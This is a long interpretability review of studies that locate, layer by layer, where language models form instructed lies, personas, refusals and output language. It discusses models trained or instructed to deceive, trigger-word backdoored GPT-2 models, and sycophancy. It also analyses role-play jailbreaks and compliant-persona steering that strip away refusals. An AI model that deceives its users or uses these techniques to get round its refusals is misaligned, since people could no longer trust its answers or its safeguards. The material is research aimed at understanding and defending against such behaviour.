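In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion about two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (32 layers) and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct (42 layers). They used an honest, a neutral and a deceptive prompt, and trained a separate probe for each prompt and layer to predict the instructed answer from activations at the last prompt token. Probe accuracy peaked near layer 14 in Llama (44% depth) and layer 21 in Gemma (50%) under all three prompts.

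They inferred that the model keeps the facts intact through the middle layers, and that later layers then raise the score of the opposite word. They call lying "a late-stage change in token selection". They acknowledge that probes cannot prove this, and they ran no causal tests.

The probes do not support the inference even as correlational evidence. Suppose a probe trained on lying prompts predicts that a statement is true with probability σ(w · h + b). Reversing the signs of w and b gives σ(−w · h − b), which predicts the instructed lie with the same accuracy. Accuracy could therefore peak at layer 14 because the truth is clearest there or because the coming lie is.

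Long and colleagues also argue that a single boundary in the middle layers predicts the instructed answer under all three prompts. Training separate probes cannot establish this. If such a boundary existed, it would support the opposite conclusion, because the state at layer 14 would already indicate whether the model was going to answer "True" or "False", whatever the instruction.

Their second measurement is more informative about the instruction. They averaged sparse-autoencoder features over all statements and compared the averages under the honest and deceptive prompts. In Llama, the difference grew sharply between about layers 10 and 15 and peaked at layer 16. The averages under the honest and neutral prompts differed much less. Since each average covers both true and false statements, differences due to a statement's truth or the model's answer should largely cancel out, leaving mostly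 the effect of the instruction. The instruction therefore seems to reach the last prompt token by about half depth. However, some of the difference may come from the wording of the prompts, and the Llama autoencoders were trained on the base model rather than the chat model used in the experiment.

### An experiment that separates truth from the answer

A probe trained on both honest and lying prompts can separate the truth from the model's answer. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, trained one using a game. The system prompt states a secret value, 0 or 1, which the model should report to a user who claims to be an ally. To a rival, it should report the opposite. Each prompt also assigns the two values to randomly chosen letters, so a probe cannot succeed just by predicting the next letter.

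For allies, the truth and the correct move in the game are the same, so a probe trained only on allies could have learned either. Its scores on rivals always satisfy

AUC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUC for the truth

A low score for the true answer is therefore also a high score for the prescribed one, and does not show that the model no longer encodes the true answer.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to every rival in the test. At the final layer, a probe trained only on allies had an AUC of 0.006 for the truth, so it ranked nearly all the cases backwards. A probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same states, which shows that they still contained the true value in a form the first probe had missed.

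Testing a probe on honest cases does not show whether it will identify the truth in other cases. In instructed Llama-3.1-8B, two probes classified every ally case correctly under one version of the prompt, but their AUCs for the truth were 0.080 and 0.986 on rival cases.

The game is a limited test of what a model represents as true. The prompt states the secret value, so a probe may only detect a copy of it, and the combined probe could already do so perfectly at layer 4. In a harder version, an instructed Gemma-2-9B had to work out the value by comparing two quantities, and the combined probe stayed at chance through layer 16 (38% depth) before rising to 1.000. The combined probes also had about twice as many training examples as the ally-only ones. Pushing the reward-trained model along the combined probe's direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful, so the model may not use the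 information the probe found.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found a similar problem outside this game. It used a prompt that asks for statements from a dishonest person, so false statements are expected. Probes trained on ordinary kinds of truth did poorly on these statements, while a probe trained on all the kinds together did well.

The equivalent experiment for Llama-3.1-8B would train two linear probes at each layer on all four kinds of prompt in the table, one to predict the truth and the other to predict the answer. The answer depends on the combination of the truth and the instruction, so a linear probe cannot predict it from a state that only stores the two separately. The first layer at which the answer probe succeeds would show where the last prompt token begins to hold that combination.

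A causal test would compare honest and lying runs that differ only in the instruction. The researcher would average the difference in activations between them, over equal numbers of true and false statements, and use it to push the lying runs towards honesty at progressively later layers. If lying changes only the output word, in the late layers, the push should still produce true answers when applied well after layer 14. If the middle layers reverse the answer, the push should stop working there, provided that it is large enough for the later layers and that random pushes of the same size have no effect.

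### How Llama-3.1-8B reverses the truth

In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) compared honest and lying prompts at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each kind of prompt, they subtracted the average state for false statements from the average state for true ones. The two resulting directions were roughly parallel at first. In the middle layers, the lying direction began to turn away from the honest one, then became perpendicular to it and ended up pointing almost the opposite way.

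This turn can occur without the model rotating anything. Suppose a state stores the truth along a direction u and the coming answer along a perpendicular direction v. Under honest prompts the two agree, so true and false statements differ along u + v. Under lying prompts they disagree, so the difference is along u − v. The cosine similarity between these two differences is

cosine = (|u|² − |v|²) / (|u|² + |v|²)

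The measure is 1 before the answer has formed, 0 when the truth and the answer are equally strong, and close to −1 when the answer dominates. This explanation is an inference, but it fits the secret-value game, where the truth was still present in the final layer even though a probe trained on honest cases gave reversed results. It also implies that the answer starts to form in the middle layers, much earlier than a change of word in the late layers would suggest.

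The causal evidence also points to the middle layers. Yang and colleagues copied the average outputs of individual attention heads from runs where the model lied into runs where it answered honestly. Copying from a few heads in the middle layers moved the answer towards the lie and produced the turn, while copying from the same number of random heads had almost no effect. They conclude that the turn and the lie have a common cause, since the test does not show that the turn produces the lie.

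Huan and colleagues traced a different kind of lie through the same model. They told the model to lie when answering questions such as "What is the capital of Australia?", so it had to invent an answer. At the template tokens between the question and the reply, the logit lens already shows candidates such as "Sydney" and "Melbourne" in the middle and late layers.

To find out which parts of the calculation the lie depends on, Huan and colleagues switched off different components on 200 examples:

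| What they switched off | Layers where this disrupted the lie most |
|---|---|
| MLP blocks at the template tokens | 1–15 (up to 47%) |
| Attention from the template tokens to the subject, such as "Australia" | around 10 (31%) |
| Attention from the template tokens to the words asking for a lie | 11–12 (34–38%) |
| Attention output at the last prompt token | around 13 (41%) |

The model seems to combine the question with the instruction to lie at the template tokens, then gather the result at the last prompt token. The researchers did not find the same dependence on the template tokens when the model told the truth. Switching off 12 of the model's 1,024 attention heads lowered its rate of false answers to about its normal error rate.

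These layer numbers are approximate, because the first three tests switched off five neighbouring layers at a time. On the measure of lying, a convincing lie scores 9, gibberish 3 and the truth 0, so a lower score can partly reflect damage to the model. However, the researchers checked the replies and found that the model often went back to telling the truth.

Llama-3.1-8B therefore seems to complete most of the computation that produces a lie by about layer 15, close to where its refusal of borderline requests becomes fixed. On this evidence, the probe peak at layer 14 comes near the end of that computation, and the late layers mainly turn the result into a word. The evidence would be stronger if one study had used both probes and interventions on the same kind of lie, since inventing a capital city may take different steps from swapping "True" and "False".

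Agreeing with a user's mistake seems to involve some of the same machinery as lying on instruction. Yang and colleagues saw the same turn when a prompt told Llama to agree with a false opinion. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) ranked attention heads by their effect on such agreement and on instructed lying, in three models with up to 8 billion parameters. The two sets of effects correlated at 0.49 to 0.93.

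### Looking for the suppressed truth with the logit lens

If a lying model first works out the true answer and then suppresses it, a lens might show the true answer in the middle layers. *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) tested this on GPT-2 models fine-tuned to give wrong answers when a trigger word appeared and correct answers otherwise. The logit lens recovered the true answer in only 5% to 15% of cases.

This is weak evidence that the truth was absent, and Nyoma attributes the low figure to the logit lens, which usually works poorly on middle layers. The study was also small, with 20 held-out facts, so 5% to 15% would be only one to three answers. Pushing GPT-2 small's state towards honesty raised the number of correct answers from an average of 7.7 to 10 out of 20, so some of the missing answers could be recovered by other means.

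A low figure might also be correct for this kind of model. Fine-tuning could have taught GPT-2 to produce a wrong answer from the trigger and the question without first working out the right one. A model instructed to give the opposite of the truth can't do this, because it has to use the truth to follow the instruction. The GPT-2 result is therefore weak evidence about whether instructed chat models still represent the truth when they lie.

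### Settling an answer and settling on honesty

The word a model gives as its answer can become visible in much later layers than those that determine whether the answer is a lie. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, tracked the probability of the correct answer in nine models as they wrote out their reasoning. In 12 of 14 set-ups with Llama-3.1-8B, more than 80% of the rise in this probability came in the last 13% of layers (about four of 32). Using the logit lens and measuring probabilities can both exaggerate how late the rise comes.

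Li and colleagues therefore also removed the direction of the answer's first word from the state at four depths. The table shows how often this switched the final answer between right and wrong in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which has 64 layers.

| Task | Layer 32 (50%) | Layer 48 (75%) | Layer 55 (86%) | Layer 62 (97%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProsQA (planning) | 10% | 25% | 55% | 30% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 40% | 20% | 10% | 10% |

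The late layers mattered most for planning, and the middle layer mattered most for mathematics. Each figure comes from only 20 questions and uses whichever of four strengths changed the answer's probability most. At the higher strengths the model sometimes repeated fragments of words, so some of the changes reflect broken text.

An answer that appears in late layers can still appear at an early step of the reasoning. On one planning question, the same model gave the correct answer a probability above 0.8 from the first step, then went on to write over 30 more. Across all nine models, 58% of the mismatches between the internal answer and the written reasoning were cases like this, where the model kept writing steps after it had reached an answer internally.

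None of these measurements show when a model settles on being honest. The tasks gave the models no reason to lie, and the researchers tracked only the correct answer. Honesty depends on how the answer relates to what the model represents as true. A model told to lie about Australia's capital may settle on giving a false answer before it favours "Sydney" over "Melbourne". On a hard mathematics problem, the instruction to lie can take effect at the start, even though the model must work out the right answer before it can reliably avoid giving it. A model can also settle on a wrong answer through a miscalculation, with no dishonesty at any layer.

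A researcher would need different tests to find where a model settles whether to answer truthfully and where it settles which answer to give. For truthfulness, the researcher would change the instruction and look for the last layer at which this still changes whether the answer is true. For the answer itself, the researcher would change the facts in the question and look for the last layer at which this still changes the answer word.

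Nearly all of this evidence comes from models that researchers told or trained to lie, and spontaneous lies may form differently. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) found that probes trained on the last prompt token before spontaneous lies did poorly at every layer. Probes trained on the words of the replies did much better, and also recognised instructed lies with up to 98% accuracy. A model that lies without instructions may settle on the lie only as it writes the reply, in which case no layer would show the decision at the end of the prompt.

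## Persona and its effect on refusal

A chat model that refuses a request in its normal voice may comply when a prompt tells it to play someone else. A persona is the character a model speaks as, such as a pirate or a nurse, and a trait is one disposition of that character, such as humour or malice. Chat models have a default character. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) traces it to training, in which a model first learns to continue text by all kinds of speakers, then learns to play one in particular, a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant.

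In the pirate example, the persona could change how the model interprets the break-in request, which would have to happen fairly early. It could also weaken a refusal that has already formed, or change only the wording of the refusal.

### Persona vectors and the assistant axis

Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, describe the method and build on it. For each trait, the researcher writes five pairs of system prompts, in which one prompt induces the trait and the other suppresses it. The model answers 20 questions under all ten prompts, which gives 200 replies. The persona vector at layer l is

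v(l) = average h(l) with the trait − average h(l) without it

where h(l) is averaged over all the tokens of a reply.

Chen and colleagues tested every fourth layer to find where steering with this vector works best. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, they recommended layer 20 (71% depth) for most traits and layer 16 for the tendency to make things up. In the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B, they recommended layer 16 (50%). Because they skipped layers, the best one could be one or two layers away from their recommendation.

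Lu and colleagues wanted to measure how far a model has moved from its default character. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer 240 questions as each of 275 characters, from tutors to ghosts. A second model checked which replies were in character, and the average state over those replies gave a vector for each role. The assistant axis is

axis(l) = average h(l) as the default assistant − average of the role vectors at layer l

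The axis is close to the main dimension along which the role vectors differ (cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer). The default assistant lies almost at one end of that dimension, near roles such as consultant and reviewer. Pushing the models away from that end at a middle layer made them more likely to invent a name or birthplace for themselves.

The axis partly predates assistant training. When Lu and colleagues added it to two base models, the models more often described themselves as having helpful human jobs, such as therapist or consultant.

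The axis also affects how models respond to harmful requests. Prompts that assign a harmful persona produced harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions alone. Lu and colleagues reduced this with activation capping:

h ← h − v · min(v · h − τ, 0)

Here v is the assistant axis scaled to length 1, and τ is a threshold. If the state's component along v is below τ, the formula raises it to τ. Otherwise, it leaves the state unchanged. Capping the state at layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B (72% to 83% depth) and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B (70% to 89%) cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of ability.

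Lu and colleagues chose these fairly late layers because they gave the best balance between safety and ability. This doesn't show that personas affect harmful answers there, since capping may just harm ability less at that depth. Steering towards the assistant at a middle layer also reduced harmful answers. In most cases the model still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer, so the axis seems to control more than refusal.

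### From the persona's words to the reply

The words that set a persona usually come at the start of the prompt, so attention has to carry their effect to the tokens of the reply. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) traces this process in Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers. The model answered multiple-choice questions as a "good student", a "bad student" and so on, and only one word changed between prompts. Poonia and Jain took questions that the model got right as one student and wrong as the other, then copied the output of one block at a time from the first run into the second.

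Copying helped most for the MLP blocks in layers 1 to 3 and the attention blocks in layers 9 to 11 (56% to 69% depth). At the first of these MLP blocks, copying the output at the identity word alone worked nearly as well as copying it at every token. Several middle-layer heads attended particularly to that word, and did so less when the early MLP outputs came from a different kind of persona. The early blocks therefore seem to add meaning to the identity word, which the middle attention blocks then use.

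The probability of the correct answer differed by an average of only 0.0027 between descriptions with negative words and those with positive words. Choosing an answer as a "bad student" may also involve different mechanisms from speaking like a pirate for several paragraphs.

Izawa and colleagues studied six traits that show in the writing itself and compared the direction of each trait's persona vector across layers. The direction changed gradually in the early layers, turned sharply at one attention block, and stayed almost constant after that. The sharp turn came in layer 20 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B (71%) and layer 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B (44%). Steering the output of a single block had a large effect only at these attention blocks, except for one trait in Qwen that responded at layer 19. Within each of the two blocks, the same three heads contributed most for all six traits.

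In a second experiment on Qwen, Izawa and colleagues used system prompts that asked for a trait and switched off the strongest heads in layer 20, then those in layers 15 and 19. The trait faded quickly while the text stayed coherent. Switching off random heads, or the strongest ones in layers 24 and 18, had little effect. This is better evidence than the turn alone because it shows that a prompted persona depends on those heads.

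This result still doesn't show that the model has settled its persona at the last prompt token by layer 20. The vectors are averages over whole replies, and after the first few words the model can also pick up the persona from its own text. The heads may help it do so. The single turn also doesn't appear in every model. Gemma-3-12B showed several turns, and in the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B the important heads were spread over several layers.

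A trait can be detected in a model's activations before the layer where these heads act. *DPN-LE* (2026) plots MLP activations for high and low levels of a trait, and the two separate from layer 14 in Qwen2.5-7B (50% of the model's depth) and layer 12 in LLaMA-3-8B (38%), counting from zero. A trained probe might find the difference earlier, because such plots show only the largest sources of variation.

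Different parts of a character may also form at different depths. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to count features in Gemma-3-4B (34 layers) at the tokens between turns and at the words "you" and "I". The number of features that set a tone, such as formal or childlike, rose from 5 at layer 9 to 48 at layer 17, then fell to 36 at layer 22. The number for subject matter, such as animals or teaching, rose from 2 to 24 to 42 at the same layers. Role-play characters kept many of the default assistant's features, so the model seems to add a character to the assistant instead of replacing it. Characters in stories that the model wrote shared very few of those features. Steering at layer 29 (85% depth) had so little effect in early trials that the researchers left that layer out.

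### Middle layers carry a persona between tokens

Attention heads read two stored vectors from each earlier token: a key, which affects how much weight the token gets, and a value, which holds what the head takes from it. In *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) took Llama-3.1-8B while it was replying as a terse nurse and replaced its stored keys and values with those from a run in which it played an anxious coding student.

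Overwriting layers 1 to 8 left the nurse's reply fluent and added none of the student's phrases. Overwriting layers 9 to 20 added 15.5 such phrases per 100 words, with fairly varied vocabulary. Overwriting layers 21 to 31 added 10.5 per 100 words but made the text very repetitive. The middle layers therefore transferred the persona best, though the study used one pair of characters and ten short replies per setting. The replacement vectors also came from the student's own words, so some phrases may have been copied from that text rather than produced by the persona.

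The same researchers found that when they pushed the state towards the student at layer 24 or 28, the change had disappeared by the next token. They call this a reset, but most of it follows from the architecture, because at later tokens only the few layers after the push can access the changed state. A persona lasts because the model can infer it again at every token from the prompt and the reply so far.

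Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, also found the middle layers most important, in this case for habits that a model had learned under a particular system prompt. They trained Qwen3-4B (36 layers) and Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) in habits such as mentioning goblins or cheating on coding tasks. They then replaced a trained model's states at one layer with those of the same model before training. The habit weakened most when they did this in the middle layers. They summarise the effect over layers 11 to 19, which are 31% to 53% of the way through Qwen3-4B and 34% to 59% of the way through Llama-3.1-8B.

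If the model showed the habit mainly under the original system prompt, replacing the states at that prompt's tokens removed more of it. The tokens that open the assistant's turn mattered more when the habit had spread to other personas. Zhao, Wu and colleagues suggest that those shared tokens carry the default character, while the system prompt's tokens carry the one specific to that prompt.

The peak in the middle layers is partly a result of the method. Later layers still have the trained weights, so they can restore the habit after an early replacement, while a late replacement happens after other tokens have already read the information they use. The band therefore shows the layers where these tokens hold information that other tokens have not yet used. A habit such as mentioning goblins is also only one part of a persona.

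Usama and Chang (2026) found in *The System Prompt Illusion* that persona prompts change far more of the network than safety prompts do. They tested 17 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and counted the layers where a system prompt clearly changed how the states of different tokens relate to one another. In the 14 smaller models, persona prompts changed an average of 50% of layers, while safety prompts changed 7%. A prompt to act as a Shakespearean actor changed 61%, and one to act as a kindergarten teacher changed 36%.

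Usama and Chang conclude that models register safety prompts without acting on them deeply. Their measurement is weak evidence for this because the score varies roughly with the square of a change's size, so it barely responds to small changes. Refusal can depend on a single direction in the residual stream, so a safety prompt could greatly affect refusals while hardly affecting the score.

### A compliant persona added at layer 20

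Zhong and Li make the most direct claim about depth in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*. They argue that persona determines whether a model expresses a refusal it has already computed. They built a "compliant" persona vector for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B from the states at the last prompt token, and added it at layer 20 (63% and 71% depth, respectively) while the models responded to 313 harmful requests. In some runs they also removed the state's component along the persona direction, at the same layer or a nearby one.

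| Change to the model | Llama refusals | Qwen refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Compliant vector added at layer 20 | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Added, and persona direction removed at layer 18 | 1.9% | 28.1% |
| Added, and persona direction removed at layer 20 | 96.8% | 67.1% |
| Added, and persona direction removed at layer 22 | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| Added, and persona direction removed at layer 24 | 49.8% | 38.3% |
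| Added, and a random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6% | 32.3% |

Zhong and Li infer that persona acts on refusal in a late band, at about layers 20 to 22. The result at layer 20 cannot support this, because the removal there just undoes the addition. If d is the persona direction at length 1 and s is the size of the push, the state after both steps is

h + s · d − (d · (h + s · d)) · d = h − (d · h) · d

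The push s cancels completely, so 96.8% is the refusal rate of a model that received no push and lost only its own component along d. This is almost the normal rate of 97.4%, which means Llama's ordinary refusals hardly depend on that component at layer 20.

The failure at layer 18 is just as easy to explain, because the removal took place two layers before Zhong and Li added the vector. If they had added it at layer 12, the sweep would probably have found a different "band". Repeating the sweep with the vector added at several different layers would show whether the band stays in place or moves with the point of addition.

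Within four layers of the push at layer 20, much of its effect had spread beyond the persona direction. In Llama, removing that direction at layer 22 restored most refusals, but removing it at layer 24 recovered only about half of the lost refusals. In Qwen, removal at layer 24 recovered about a sixth. The layers after 20 process the push and write their results into the residual stream partly along other directions, and removing the persona direction leaves those results in place.

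The experiment also shows that a push at layer 20 can still stop Llama from refusing. Reblitz-Richardson's tests on the same model showed that by layer 16, removing harm from the request no longer lowered the refusal signal. Both results can be true because the refusal may still depend on another signal after it stops depending on harm, or the push may interfere with the layers that put the refusal into words.

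There are two reasons to doubt that this signal is a persona. First, Zhong and Li made the vector from positive prompts that tell the model to answer in full and never to substitute a refusal, and negative prompts that tell it to withhold information and refuse. The vector therefore mostly contrasts answering with refusing. Second, the vector is nearly perpendicular to the assistant axis (cosine similarity of 0.10 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen), so it has little to do with whether the model is in its default character.

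The other is the overlap with the refusal direction. The cosine similarity is −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, and Zhong and Li argue that such small values rule out direct cancellation. But they scaled the vector to three times a reference length, which moves Llama's state 3 × 0.18 = 0.54 reference lengths against the refusal direction, and Qwen's about 0.84. Whether that is enough to cancel a refusal depends on how strong the refusal signal is at layer 20. Removing the overlap from the vector before adding it would test this. Adding a random vector of the same size would also help, since the experiment's only random control was a removal.

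### Judges disagree after early refusal steering

Zhong and Li's other argument for a late effect is that adding the refusal direction back worked at late layers but not at an early one. They searched the replies for refusal phrases, used the classifier Llama Guard to label each reply safe or unsafe, and used GPT-4o to rate how much usable harmful information it contained, from 0 to 3. All the results below are for Llama with the compliant vector added.

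| Further change | Refusal phrase found | Llama Guard: unsafe | Harmful information (0–3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 41.9% | 0.61 |
| Refusal added at layer 14 | 2.6% | 98.1% | 0.01 |
| Refusal added at layer 22 | 42.8% | 36.1% | 0.65 |
| Refusal added at layers 22 and 24 | 65.5% | 53.7% | 0.22 |
| Refusal added at layer 14, persona direction removed at layer 22 | 31.9% | 85.9% | 0.00 |

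After the early push towards refusal, Llama Guard labelled nearly every reply unsafe, but GPT-4o found almost no harmful information in them, and the StrongREJECT classifier gave them an average harm score of only 0.008 out of 1. Zhong and Li count a reply as a "bypass" of the model's safeguards if it has no refusal phrase and either Llama Guard or StrongREJECT flags it. By that rule, 95.8% of these replies were bypasses, even though they seem to have contained almost nothing an attacker could use. They may have been broken or empty text that Llama Guard misjudged.

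The last row suggests that the early push itself lowers refusals. Removing the persona direction at layer 22 brought refusals back to 85.9%, but when Zhong and Li also pushed towards refusal at layer 14, the figure fell to 31.9%. Because the push lowers refusals even with the persona direction removed, it cannot show where the persona acts. Zhong and Li acknowledge that the push may introduce a separate failure, and they base their claim mainly on the removals.

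The late pushes produced more refusal phrases, but some of those replies may not have been real refusals. With pushes at layers 22 and 24, at least 29% of all replies contained a refusal phrase but were still classified as unsafe by Llama Guard. A late push towards refusal may also produce refusal phrases directly, regardless of the persona's effect in earlier layers.

### Personas set by a prompt

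A better test would set the persona in the prompt, as an attacker or a company would, and then look for the last layer at which undoing the persona's effect restores refusal. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) come closest in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*. They wrote four role-play prompts around harmful requests and split each into a persona (such as a colonel in military intelligence), a scenario, and closing instructions about the answer. The table gives averages for Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B.

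| Parts of the role-play included | Refused | Gave harmful help |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 13.9% |
| Persona | 73.3% | 17.7% |
| Persona and scenario | 23.6% | 50.5% |
| Scenario and instructions | 23.7% | 65.8% |
| All three | 4.4% | 80.2% |

The persona alone had little effect, but it made a clear difference when combined with the other parts of the prompt. The name "persona jailbreak" is therefore slightly misleading, since much of the effect comes from the scenario and the instructions.

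Chowdhury and colleagues then compared harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics. If r is the average difference between the two groups' states without the role-play, and δ is the same difference with it, the share that survives is

(δ · r) / (r · r)

In the last quarter of the layers, when the role-play had overturned a refusal, this share was 0.75 to 0.80 at the tokens of the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the tokens that open the assistant's turn. When the model still refused, the share at those opening tokens was 0.26 to 0.30. The models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones after the role-play, but much less so where the reply begins. If Zhong and Li's account applied here, and the model fully computed a refusal but failed to express it, the distinction should have been stronger at those tokens.

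The researchers restored refusals by shifting the states at those opening tokens towards their average without the scenario. They did this at two layers per model, which they chose using a separate set of requests.

| Model | Layers | Layers changed, from 0 (relative depth) | Change in harmful help, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 12, 13 (38–41%) | −54.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 21, 22 (50–52%) | −71.7 |
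| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 15, 17 (54–61%) | −36.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 17, 19 (43–48%) | −13.2 |

These figures are for prompts without the persona. Undoing the persona's own contribution reduced help with harmful requests by only 16.1 percentage points in Gemma and 3.7 in Llama, and did not reduce it in the Qwen models. Shifting away from the scenario also increased refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma.

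In Llama, replacing the outputs of three attention heads in layer 15 with their outputs from a prompt without the scenario cut harmful help by 56.2 points. For the closing instructions, the MLP block in layer 10 had the largest effect, at 33.3 points. The researchers also searched layers 27 and 28, but selected only sites in layers 10 to 15. This finding suggests that role-play affects refusal while the refusal is still forming, well before layer 20. It does not rule out a further effect in later layers, because undoing a change in the middle layers can also prevent its later effects.

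Real role-play prompts also relate to refusal differently than the compliant vector does. According to *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), the direction that a role-play prompt adds to a harmful request has a cosine similarity of +0.65 with the refusal direction in Llama-3.1-8B, whereas the compliant vector's was −0.18. In Mistral-7B the similarity is +0.74, yet the role-play attack succeeded 86% of the time. Steering with the compliant vector therefore imitates a role-play prompt poorly.

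The default character can also limit the effect of a prompt. In Zhao, Wu and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-4B accepted none of the harmful requests without a system prompt and 76% when a system prompt told it to accept them. After training made it accept all of them, it still accepted 26% when a system prompt told it to refuse.

A model's idea of who is asking can also affect refusal, and it seems to act earlier than the character the model plays. Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Who's asking?*, steered Llama 2 13B chat, a 40-layer model, with vectors for traits of the user. They tried every second layer from 5 to 39 and found the largest effect at layer 13 (33% depth). Subtracting a "selfish" vector there raised the share of disguised harmful requests that the model answered from 39% to 52%, while subtracting a refusal vector raised it only slightly. Their readings of the model's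 internal states suggest that some user personas lead the model to interpret a dangerous question more charitably. If so, the persona must act before the model has finished interpreting the request.

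## Output language

A model given an English system prompt and a French request for break-in instructions may begin its reply with "Sorry" or "Désolé". Experiments that change a model's internal states have placed the choice of language before the last layers for some languages and tasks. Earlier work with the logit lens had suggested that models settle on a language only in their last layers, because English words rank highest almost until the end.

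### English words in the middle layers

Wendler and colleagues gave Llama-2 short tasks with one obvious answer. In one task, the prompt lists four French words with their Chinese translations and ends with a fifth French word, such as "fleur" (flower). They picked answers that are a single token in both Chinese and English, so the logit lens gives a clear probability for each version at every layer.

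In all three model sizes, neither the Chinese word nor "flower" had a noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. "Flower" then rose steeply, even though the prompt contained no English, and the Chinese word overtook it only near the end. In the 80-layer version, English was ahead in layers 41 to 70 (51% to 88% depth) and Chinese in layers 71 to 80. In most languages, English words came first even when the model only had to repeat a word.

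One interpretation is that Llama-2 translates the problem into English, solves it there and translates the answer back. Wendler and colleagues prefer the interpretation that the middle layers represent concepts that belong to no language. English made up about 90% of Llama-2's training text, so these concepts may be closer to English words than to Chinese ones. The logit lens maps every state to a word, so it would show "flower" because that is the nearest word to the concept.

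To support the concept reading, they measured how much of a state lies along the directions of output words. On a scale where a typical word scores 100%, the 80-layer model's states stayed at around 20% until layer 70, then rose to about 30% as the decoded words shifted to Chinese. The logit lens therefore misses most of a middle-layer state, and the missing part could include the choice of Chinese. They avoided the tuned lens because its learned correction could itself have turned an English state into a Chinese word.

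### English, or concepts close to English

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) argue that models work in English. They had four models write sentences in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin, and used the logit lens to check whether each word's English equivalent appeared in the model's layers. In Mandarin, it appeared for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B, a model trained on 23 languages. The English words were mostly nouns and verbs. In Llama and Aya, grammatical words such as articles rarely appeared in English first, which suggests that these models don't compose an English sentence and then translate it.

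Schut and colleagues also steered the models towards topics such as animals. Steering vectors made from English sentences worked better than vectors made from sentences in the output language. Steering gives stronger evidence than the lens because it changes what the model writes, but the English vectors might work better only because the models represent English text more accurately.

*Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) tested whether languages share concepts in Llama-2-7B. The researchers took the model's states for a word such as "book" from translation prompts in several languages, averaged them, and inserted the average into a prompt for translating "lemon" from French to Chinese. The model wrote the Chinese word for "book", and averaging improved its accuracy. If each language had its own version of the concept, the average should have been an unusable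 mixture. However, a model that had already turned every input into an English word would also pass this test.

The best evidence that English is not essential comes from models with different training data. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) compared three 40-layer models with 13 billion parameters each on tasks with Japanese answers.

| Model | Training text | Language in the middle layers |
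|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 90% English, 0.1% Japanese | English |
| Swallow | Llama-2's, then further text that was 90% Japanese | English and Japanese |
| LLM-jp | Half English, half Japanese | Mostly Japanese |

In LLM-jp's middle layers, English was more probable than Japanese when the model had to write French, and Japanese was more probable than English when it had to write Chinese. The middle layers seem to favour whichever well-trained language is closer to the output language. On a small set of questions whose answers differ between countries, such as when the school year starts, they also first gave a higher probability to the answer from the favoured language's culture.

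*What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (Trinley, Nakai and colleagues, 2025) applied the logit lens to Aya-23-8B as it translated from English to Chinese. Several languages appeared at once in layers 20 to 27 of 32 (63% to 84% depth). English was the strongest, but Japanese also appeared, although the task didn't involve it. In the same task, English dominated in Llama-3.1-8B and Chinese in Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B. This single task is a weak test, because English was the input and Chinese the output. But over 54 translation tasks, Aya differed clearly from Llama in how strongly 8 of 13 languages appeared.

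Model size may also matter. In *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025) gave Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models multiple-choice questions in many languages. In their middle layers, the smaller models favoured the English versions of the answers, while the larger ones favoured the prompt's own language, from about layer 22 of 46 in Gemma-2-27B. Schut and colleagues found the most English in that same model, but they checked only whether an English equivalent appeared at all. Lim and colleagues also included the answer options in the prompt, in the prompt's own language, which may have made those words more probable.

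The concept reading fits the evidence better overall. A model's middle layers lean towards the languages that dominated its training, most often English. The concept reading also fits Kompella and Mahajan's finding that harm signals are nearly identical across languages in the middle layers of Sarvam-30B.

### Patching a good translation into a bad one

Qian and Scherrer used activation patching to separate what a model says from the language it says it in. They looked for sentences that a model translates well in one direction and badly in another. For example, Gemma-3-4B might translate a sentence well from Hindi to English but badly from Kashmiri to Chinese. Both prompts express the same content, so activations from the successful translation can supply content, a target language or both.

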